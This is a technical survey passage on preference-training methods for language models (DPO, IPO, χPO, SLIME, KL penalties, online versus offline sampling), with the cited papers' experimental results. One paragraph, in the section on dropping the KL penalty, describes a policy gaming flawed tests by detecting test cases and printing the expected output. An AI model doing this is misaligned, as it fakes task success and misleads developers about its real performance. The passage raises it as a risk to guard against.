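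Hybrid-DPO's use of total log-probabilities is a weakness. A reference model will often appear to prefer the rejected response simply because the chosen one is longer, so the correction is strongest for many pairs with long chosen responses. In the running example, the chosen response is shorter, and Hybrid-DPO leaves the DPO loss unchanged even though the pair is wrongly ordered under SimPO. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the method can amplify label noise. When the reference is right and the label is wrong, the correction removes the reference signal that would have limited the damage.

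Cho and colleagues replace the frozen reference with a temporary one. For each batch, they shift the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average preference margin, then give less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks most. With three seeds on Mistral 7B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%, compared with 31.4% for SimPO. With 20% of the training labels flipped, it reached 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for SimPO. Building the temporary reference requires an extra gradient computation per batch, so the method gives up the efficiency that made reference-free training attractive.

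A developer with a fixed dataset can cache the reference log-probabilities, so memory is not a good reason to drop the reference model. SimPO is worth trying for a chat model if the developer has time to tune it and checks whether math performance drops. ORPO suits a team that starts from a base model and wants to run only one training stage. DPO with a cached reference is the safer choice if the labels are noisy or the developer has little time for tuning.

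## Is explicit control of drift necessary?

Classic RLHF has an explicit KL penalty that a developer can measure and adjust during training, but DPO does not. DPO's derivation guarantees the right amount of drift only at the exact optimum, so the drift in a real run depends on how the loss behaves during training. Several later methods add limits on drift that DPO lacks, while much recent reinforcement learning has dropped the KL penalty.

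### Penalties on fresh samples and on stored pairs

In reinforcement learning, the training code measures drift on responses the policy has just generated. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.69 points from the reward for a response that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the policy starts to favor a strange new response, that response soon appears among the samples and is penalized.

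DPO computes log-ratios only for the two responses in each stored pair. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show how much restraint that provides. Let ρ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. While ρ is small, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta\rho}{2} \;+\; \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

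As the gap widens, the middle term lowers the loss and the squared term raises it. In the running example, ρ is 4 and β is 0.1, so the three terms are 0.69, −0.20 and +0.02, which add up to the loss of 0.51.

The squared term stands in for the KL penalty. If the policy had written both responses, the term's average gradient would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. This condition holds at the start of training if the pairs came from the reference model, because the two models are still identical. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the stored responses stop representing what it writes, and the gradients no longer match. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with four possible responses. The two gradients nearly agreed with a large β, but with a small β, which lets the policy drift further, the agreement fell quickly and could become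 negative, meaning that the term increased the drift it was supposed to limit.

### Why certain preferences defeat the penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a different weakness, which comes from the labels and would remain even with perfect optimization. They start from a general objective called ΨPO:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

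Here *p*\* is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers *y* to *y′*, μ is the distribution that supplies the competing responses, τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

That choice of Ψ exaggerates differences near certainty. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100%, Ψ is infinite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, however large τ is.

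Such cases are common in real datasets because most pairs have only one label. Even if 80% of people would prefer the first response, a single label records a clear win or loss. Early stopping and the similarity between prompts keep a real DPO run from reaching the extreme, but the loss always decreases as the gap widens.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(*q*) = *q*, which can never exceed 1. For a single pair, the loss becomes

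$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

This is the form in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also multiply the loss by τ, which doesn't change where the minimum is. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The running example has a gap of 4, so its loss is (4 − 5)² = 1. Training widens the gap to 5, where the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model. If the gap exceeds 5, the same loss narrows it.

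The table shows the target gap for each loss when β and τ are both 0.1 and many people have judged the same two responses.

| Share who prefer the first response | DPO's target gap | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100%, or a single label | infinite | 5 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. When one response beat all the others in the data, DPO gave it all the probability at every value of τ they tried. When a response never won, DPO reduced its probability to zero. The second case is more common in practice, since a small dataset will contain many responses that appear once and lose. IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

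"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also explains why classic RLHF suffers less from this problem, even though it has the same theoretical optimum. Developers usually regularize the reward model, which keeps it from fitting the infinite reward gaps. Because the rewards stay finite, the KL penalty can still limit drift. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

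A drawback of IPO's finite target is that a policy with zero loss still favors the rejected response if the reference model favors it by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. For example, with τ = 0.1 and a reference gap of −30, training stops at a gap of −25.

Limiting the gap may also make models more factually reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Preference training was only part of the cause, since SFT had already made the models' answers less varied. Mistral 7B, trained for several epochs with a cap on DPO's margin, made up to 35.3% fewer of these confident errors than with standard DPO, and its general reasoning scores held up.

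### How a chosen response loses probability

IPO limits the gap between two responses, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each response's own probability close to the reference model's. Suppose the policy in the running example moves from −38 and −62 to −42 and −68. The log-ratios are now −2 and −8, the gap has grown from 4 to 6, and DPO's loss has fallen from 0.51 to about 0.44. But the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than before the move and 7.4 times less likely than under the reference model. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. IPO also allows it, since its loss is zero at −42 and −67, where the gap is exactly 5.

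Training moves in this direction for at least two reasons. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so there is more room to widen the gap by lowering the rejected response's log-probability than by raising the chosen one's. The two responses also usually share vocabulary, format and much of their content, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Hong and colleagues saw the same link in reverse when training a model to imitate chosen responses also made the rejected ones more likely.

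Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason to expect some decline in any successful run. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble the reference model's own output. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

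The right-hand side is zero for the initial policy and negative for every other policy, so the chosen responses lose probability on average as soon as the policy changes. In the experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped further. A drop in the chosen log-probability is therefore not a reason by itself to stop a run.

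It matters more which responses gain the lost probability. If they are better versions of the chosen response, the model improves. But the loss contains no information about responses outside the pair, so the ones that gain may be the opposite of what the developer wanted. For example, training on refusals can make a model refuse less. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with SFT on one sequence of actions, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

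### Adding imitation back

The usual remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response. In the example, the move to −42 and −68 lowers DPO's loss by about 0.08 but raises the chosen response's average loss per token from 1.9 to 2.1. If the per-token SFT loss has a weight above about 0.4, the move raises the total loss, so training no longer favors it.

SLIME is a recent method built around this idea. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and combine three terms:

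- An SFT term raises the probability of the chosen response.
- A penalty applies to rejected tokens that become very unlikely, since rejected responses also contain correct grammar and sound reasoning. With the default settings, a token with a probability of 1% incurs about 30 times the penalty of one with a probability of 21%.
- A margin term widens the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities and switches off completely when the gap reaches 1.5.

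Three base models were trained on UltraFeedback, with a third of the data used for SFT and the rest for preference training. MT-Bench uses an AI judge to score models' answers to multi-turn questions out of 10.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
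| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME had the best score in five of the six rows. On Gemma, removing the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Gemma to likelihood displacement, but they infer this from benchmark scores rather than measured probabilities. They also ran SimPO with a target margin of 0.2, below its recommended range, and used the same settings for every model, so the comparison is probably unfair to SimPO. SLIME has seven settings to tune.

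### When further training makes the model worse

Researchers first studied over-optimization in classic RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimized against the second model. This let them measure how the two models' scores diverged. They also studied the KL penalty, and later researchers cite the work as evidence that the penalty alone doesn't prevent over-optimization.

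DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would show the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates first rose with drift, then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the first epoch.

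IPO drifted less than DPO at the same setting. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimization, which supports the case for a finite target. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. These are small, old models, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is at current scales.

A curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to classic RLHF also described these runs:

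$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. The formula fit with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fit about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that the curve rises and then falls.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy predicted the win rate. Penalizing length didn't remove the problem. A developer who uses DPO should therefore save checkpoints during the first epoch and compare their responses, because the last checkpoint may not be the best and the loss curve won't show which one is.

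### Stronger restraint on a fixed dataset

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of drift when no new data are collected. It uses the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so a thousandfold increase counts as only 6.9. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, where *R* is the largest possible reward. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the response's high reward is a mistake, the policy ends up producing mostly that response.

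They propose the χ²-divergence, which counts the ratio itself, so the same increase counts as 1,000. It limits the largest multiplier to roughly 1 + *R*/β, or 11 in this case. A reward fitted on the reference model's responses may have a larger average error on the policy's responses. The χ²-divergence also bounds that increase, so it measures how far the developer can trust the reward.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Wherever DPO has the logarithm of a probability ratio *z*, χPO has

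$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO keeps the logarithm because the derivation requires it. χPO also clips the resulting margin to a fixed range, which prevents very large ratios from dominating.

Suppose the reference model produces a decent response 50% of the time, a poor one 40% of the time, and each of two rare ones 5% of the time. The decent response has a true reward of 0.5, one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. If the dataset contains neither rare response, there is no evidence about which is better, and the learned reward may be higher for the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the DPO policy for that mistaken reward produces the worthless rare response about 94% of the time. The probability of the decent response, the best one in the data, drops from 50% to 6%, so this is also a case of likelihood displacement. The average true reward falls from 0.30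 to 0.03. With the same mistaken reward and β, the χPO policy produces the decent response about 72% of the time and the worthless rare one 26%, for an average true reward of 0.36.

Raising β to 0.5 would also protect DPO here, at 0.33. But Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of the problem, every β leaves DPO either over-optimized or too close to the reference model. They also show that adding an SFT term to DPO fails. The known guarantees for that combination assume that any mixture of two policies is also a policy the network can represent, which isn't true of language models.

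The running example also separates the methods. Each column gives the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Loss | −40 and −60 (start) | −38 and −62 | −42 and −68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO plus per-token SFT loss, weight 1 | 2.69 | 2.41 | 2.54 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

DPO's loss is lowest when both responses have become less likely. The losses for χPO and for DPO with an SFT term are lowest when the chosen response has become more likely. IPO's loss is the same in both cases.

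Nguyen and colleagues keep the DPO loss and instead change how much each pair counts. They multiply a pair's loss by the product of its two probability ratios, up to a maximum:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. Without the cap, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty again. The cap makes this estimate less accurate but keeps training stable. At log-probabilities of −38 and −62, the ratios cancel and the weight is 1. At −42 and −68, the weight is about 0.00005, so the pair has practically no further influence, which amounts to early stopping for that pair.

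The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B. In a summarization task with a gold reward model and a very weak constraint of β = 0.01, importance-weighted DPO kept improving or leveled off, with much less drift, while most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. χPO also avoided the decline. The table shows the results on dialogue and general instructions at β = 0.05. The dialogue column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

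| Method | Dialogue | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Both χPO and the SFT term lowered the dialogue score by about four points or more. The same β constrains the model more in χPO than in DPO, so χPO might have done better with a β tuned for it. Even so, the results show that extra restraint can lower performance. It is most useful in long runs or with a small β, and a short DPO run with a reasonable β may not need it.

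### Why reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often drops the penalty

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, many developers now set the KL coefficient to zero. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves out the KL term because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Olmo 3's developers also left it out, and reported that this caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training.

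Response length explains part of the appeal of dropping the KL penalty. The penalty adds up over tokens, so small changes to each token produce a large penalty in long responses. If each token in a 10,000-token solution becomes 1% more likely on average, the log-ratio is about 100, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 10, while a correct answer typically receives a reward of 1. A developer can reduce β until the penalty no longer interferes with training, but the penalty then does little to limit drift.

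The more important reason is the quality of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A program that compares an answer with the known solution is about as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones, so the penalty is largely unnecessary for this purpose. The same pattern appears with learned rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that a better reward model worked best with a weaker penalty, while Çağatan and Akgün's runs with small reward models over-optimized without one, at least at the higher learning rate.

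A pass-or-fail reward also has a maximum. In GRPO, a prompt produces no further update once every response in its group is correct, because every reward then equals the group's mean. A learned score, however, can nearly always go higher, and DPO's loss can always fall further.

DPO still needs some control of drift. In reinforcement learning, a policy that drifts toward a bad response will sample it, receive a low reward and become less likely to produce it again. Offline DPO does not score the policy's new responses during training, so the error can persist until someone tests the finished model.

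Dropping the KL penalty has drawbacks even when the reward is checkable. Raheja and Pochhi describe how a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward without a KL term ends up writing only the highest-scoring response, which is known as preference collapse. A pass-or-fail check creates less pressure to collapse because all correct answers get the same top score, but it also gives no credit for variety or readable prose.

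The penalty also offers some protection against flawed tests. Suppose a program can pass either by solving the problem or by detecting the test cases and printing the expected output. Both earn the same reward, so the KL-regularized optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the trick stays as rare relative to real solutions as it was under the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always uses the trick is as optimal as one that always solves the problem. A developer who sets β to zero should therefore put effort into making the tests harder to exploit. If the same run also includes open-ended prompts scored by a learned reward model, the original reason for the penalty still applies to those prompts.

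## Are fresh samples from the model necessary?

Classic RLHF samples new responses from the policy throughout training, while DPO usually learns from stored ones. The two methods differ in three choices that a developer can make separately: where the responses come from, when they are generated, and which loss is used to train on them.

Training is on-policy if the model being trained writes the responses, and off-policy if they come from other models, people or earlier versions of the model. It is online if the developer keeps generating and judging new responses, and offline if the dataset is fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates these two distinctions. The choice of loss is independent of both, and DPO's loss accepts any judged pair, including one the model has just written.

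A single batch sampled from the starting model shows why the terms need separating. Training on it is offline, because no new responses arrive. It is also on-policy at first, because the policy hasn't changed yet, but it becomes more off-policy with every update. The common arrangements form a range:

| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | When new ones arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public dataset | Other models or people | Never |
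| One batch from the starting model | The starting model | Never |
| Iterative DPO | The model from the end of the last round | After each pass over the data |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy that is at most *s* updates old | Every *s* updates |
| Online DPO or GRPO | The current model | At every update |

### What the data have to cover

In classic RLHF, fresh samples are scored by a reward model trained on the same stored comparisons DPO would use. They bring no new human judgments, so it isn't obvious what fresh samples add. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent what a trained policy might write.

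They assume that the stored responses came from the reference model, and measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can raise any response's probability:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on responses like the stored ones, the trained policy falls short of the optimal value of the KL-regularized objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where *C* bounds how poorly the stored responses cover a set of policies. For DPO, that set has to include every policy the network could become, but for RLHF it only has to include policies near the reference model, because a KL penalty measured on fresh samples rules out the rest. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, the optimal RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2*R*/β, where β is the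 weight on the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model writes two equally good responses 50% of the time each and never writes a third. The best policy leaves those probabilities alone. With β = 0.1, a DPO policy whose implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both responses gives each about 45%, and nearly 10% goes to the third. Because the two errors are equal, the margin is exactly right and DPO's loss doesn't change. But the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, which online training would reveal as soon as the policy sampled the third response. In Xu and colleagues' earlier three-response example, DPO's reward errors could be arbitrarily large, whereas here the implicit reward is only 0.01 off for everything in the data.

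The result for RLHF depends on limiting the reward model's scores, which developers usually do by clipping or normalizing them. Without this limit, RLHF can fail on the same example.

The bounds are also very loose. *C* is finite because a real language model gives every response some probability, but it can be huge. In the running example, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability of −60, so a policy that always wrote that response would have a *C* of about 10²⁶. For RLHF with *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, which still allows a factor of at least 485 million. Online methods need far less coverage in theory, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how much data is enough.

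The proof suggests a simpler fix for DPO. If fresh samples help by revealing drift, they don't need preference labels. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) therefore adds a KL penalty on unlabeled fresh samples to DPO's loss, and it needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with three random seeds. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, where they trained only the last four layers, HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than PPO's, so measuring drift on fresh samples probably provides only part of the benefit of online training.

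Data can have good coverage without containing the best response. In another of their examples, the features of three responses lie on a line, with the second halfway between the others, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. Suppose the data only show the second beating the first. A policy that moves in the direction from the first to the second might give the three responses 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the pair lose probability to the third, which nobody judged. This is the desirable kind of likelihood displacement if quality keeps rising along the line.

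### What the 2024 experiments ruled out

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They tried more settings for the offline runs, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap.

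They then tested several other explanations, including that online training simply sees a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved all the responses and labels from an online run and shuffled them into a fixed dataset. Offline training on this dataset did little better than before on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it came close to online training. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm, so the samples could be a little out of date.

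The test shows that having the right responses somewhere in the dataset is often not enough. The model also has to train on them at a time when they match what it currently writes. This is consistent with the coverage theorem, because a policy trained on shuffled data takes a different path from the online policy and may drift toward responses the online policy never wrote.

Better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which was far better than the SFT model, and it improved only slightly. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' later finding that training can fail when both responses are well beyond the model's current level. Offline training did benefit when the data came from a model close to the starting policy, much as it does in the first steps of an online run.

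As in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to response quality. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked just under 50% correctly but wrote better responses. The gap in quality persisted with a loss that didn't contrast two responses, and also with larger policies. These models were small by current standards, so the scaling result is weak evidence about today's models.

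In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples matter. They trained models with PPO on tasks where response length determined the true reward, and varied how many responses they sampled from the policy at a time. Each update used 64 responses, so a batch of 64 was always fresh, while most of a batch of 256 was out of date by the time PPO used it.

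When the reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. The advantage grew when most responses in the preference data were unusually short for the starting model. When the reward favored responses near the average length of 203, fresher samples made almost no difference, and training on the freshest samples was less stable for some algorithms. The need for new samples therefore depends on how much the model has to change, and a developer who only wants a slightly different tone may not need them.

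Using a response more than once is less harmful than using an old one. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because it excludes responses that have become too unlike the current policy. An imitation method without this safeguard improved with two updates but got worse with many more. Tajwar and colleagues also found that losses that lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO's and PPO's do, generally beat pure imitation, and that this benefit adds to the benefit of fresh samples.

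### How fresh is fresh enough

More recently, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the whole range from offline to online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems with checkable answers and, separately, on real user requests scored by a reward model. Even their offline run used responses from the starting model, so the comparison measures the effect of updating the samples during training, not the effect of replacing another model's responses with the policy's own.

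The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as judge, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. A dash means the paper has no result for that setting.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
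| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. In math, occasional updates were enough to gain the other half. With *s* = 100, the model wrote answers to 6,400 problems at a time and did as well as when it wrote new answers at every step. In chat, training was too unstable to use at *s* = 100. At *s* = 10, the Arena-Hard score was about 7 points below online DPO's, although AlpacaEval 2 showed almost no difference.

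The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than the choice between old and new samples. GRPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard, and the two were level in math. Neither combining the losses nor using every correct-incorrect pair instead of one pair per problem substantially changed the math results.

Two details of the setup probably widen the gap with offline DPO. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, so the offline run trained on the same pairs repeatedly. Choosing the best checkpoint limits the harm from this repetition, but most offline DPO runs have tens of thousands of pairs and make only a few passes. In math, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model, whereas the offline run kept it frozen. This difference can't explain the chat results, because all the chat runs kept the reference model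 frozen.

Online DPO had its own instabilities. Without updates to the reference model, math answers could get so short that accuracy fell. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied during online math training, and a bonus for variety did not reliably prevent this. However, the chosen responses lost little probability in math, so adding an SFT term to prevent that loss gave no benefit. Fresh samples seem to have already reduced this loss, known as likelihood displacement.

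The improvement was also largely limited to what the reward measured. Online training on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and math prompts raised it to 57.3 and kept the chat gains. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and the benefit of training on a model's own samples may depend on how good that model already is.

### When another model's responses work better

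Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that it does. They ran two rounds of DPO on several models. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, and the on-policy pairs came from the model as it stood at the start of each round. The same small preference model labeled both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

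| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

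Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses than from other models' responses. Zephyr, which started from a much weaker checkpoint, at first gained more from other models' responses, but after one round of training on them, its own became far more useful. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, always did better with other models' responses, though they barely improved it.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely writes anything good enough to learn from, so it needs diverse responses from elsewhere. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs. They place a model in the second stage if the preference model prefers its responses to the off-policy ones more than half the time.

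To separate the effects of quality and authorship, they gave Zephyr a third dataset, written by Llama 3. Its responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Used first, it raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Used after a round of UltraFeedback, it added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. These results fit the account, but they come from one model, and more data from the same source would probably add less in any case. Zephyr's own pairs also beat Llama 3's in the second round, so quality may not be the only thing that matters at that stage.

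The test predicts the better data source in 14 of the 15 DPO cases (five models, each with three starting points). Eight of the 14 correct predictions count for less, because the two sources differ by less than two points. All eight involve weak models, and in one of them, Pythia 6.9B's first round, both sources made the model worse.

The exception is Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, so by the test on-policy data should have worked better, but off-policy data added 8.5 points and on-policy data only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons after a correction for length. But the test was supposed to measure quality. Correcting every comparison for length might fix the test.

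They also tried SLiC, the hinge-loss method. The pattern was similar, except that Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when on-policy training followed off-policy training. The test had indicated on-policy data here too, so comparing the responses' quality couldn't have predicted the collapse, whatever its cause.

Training on whichever source the judge prefers is a simpler rule than dividing training into two distinct stages, and the evidence supports it better. The test doesn't measure diversity, and the results don't require a sharp boundary between stages. The test is still useful because it requires only a few samples and judgments before training.

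These results seem to conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh samples matter most when good responses are far from what the model writes, but that study compared fresh samples with older ones from the same policy, while Zephyr's alternative was better responses from other models. The length reward in Tajwar and colleagues' study also rose steadily as responses got shorter, so the policy could improve in small steps. A weak chat model may not write any responses that would help it improve.

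### What rollouts cost

Online training needs one part of the system to generate text quickly and another to update the model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they combined math and chat. After each update, the system copies the new weights to the generation servers. The servers then generate responses, and a reward model or answer checker must score them before the next update can begin. Each math update with GRPO required generating and checking 512 answers, eight for each of 64 problems.

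Semi-online training relaxes this schedule. If the weights on the servers change only every 10 updates, the servers can process all the prompts for those updates in parallel without waiting for the trainer. The time saved depends on the software, and Lanchantin and colleagues don't report a measured speedup.

Rollouts cost much more when the model has to use outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this for an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web over many turns. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the run would last 17 to 25 hours. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the services' rate limits.

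They therefore trained their agent, OffSeeker, offline. They first trained it to imitate 33,000 research sessions, most of them produced by stronger models. The model then attempted each task several times, a language model scored the attempts, and they used DPO to train the model on about 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts. DPO improved the scores on all six benchmarks, for example from 47.6 to 51.5 on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and from 24.2 to 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese web searches.

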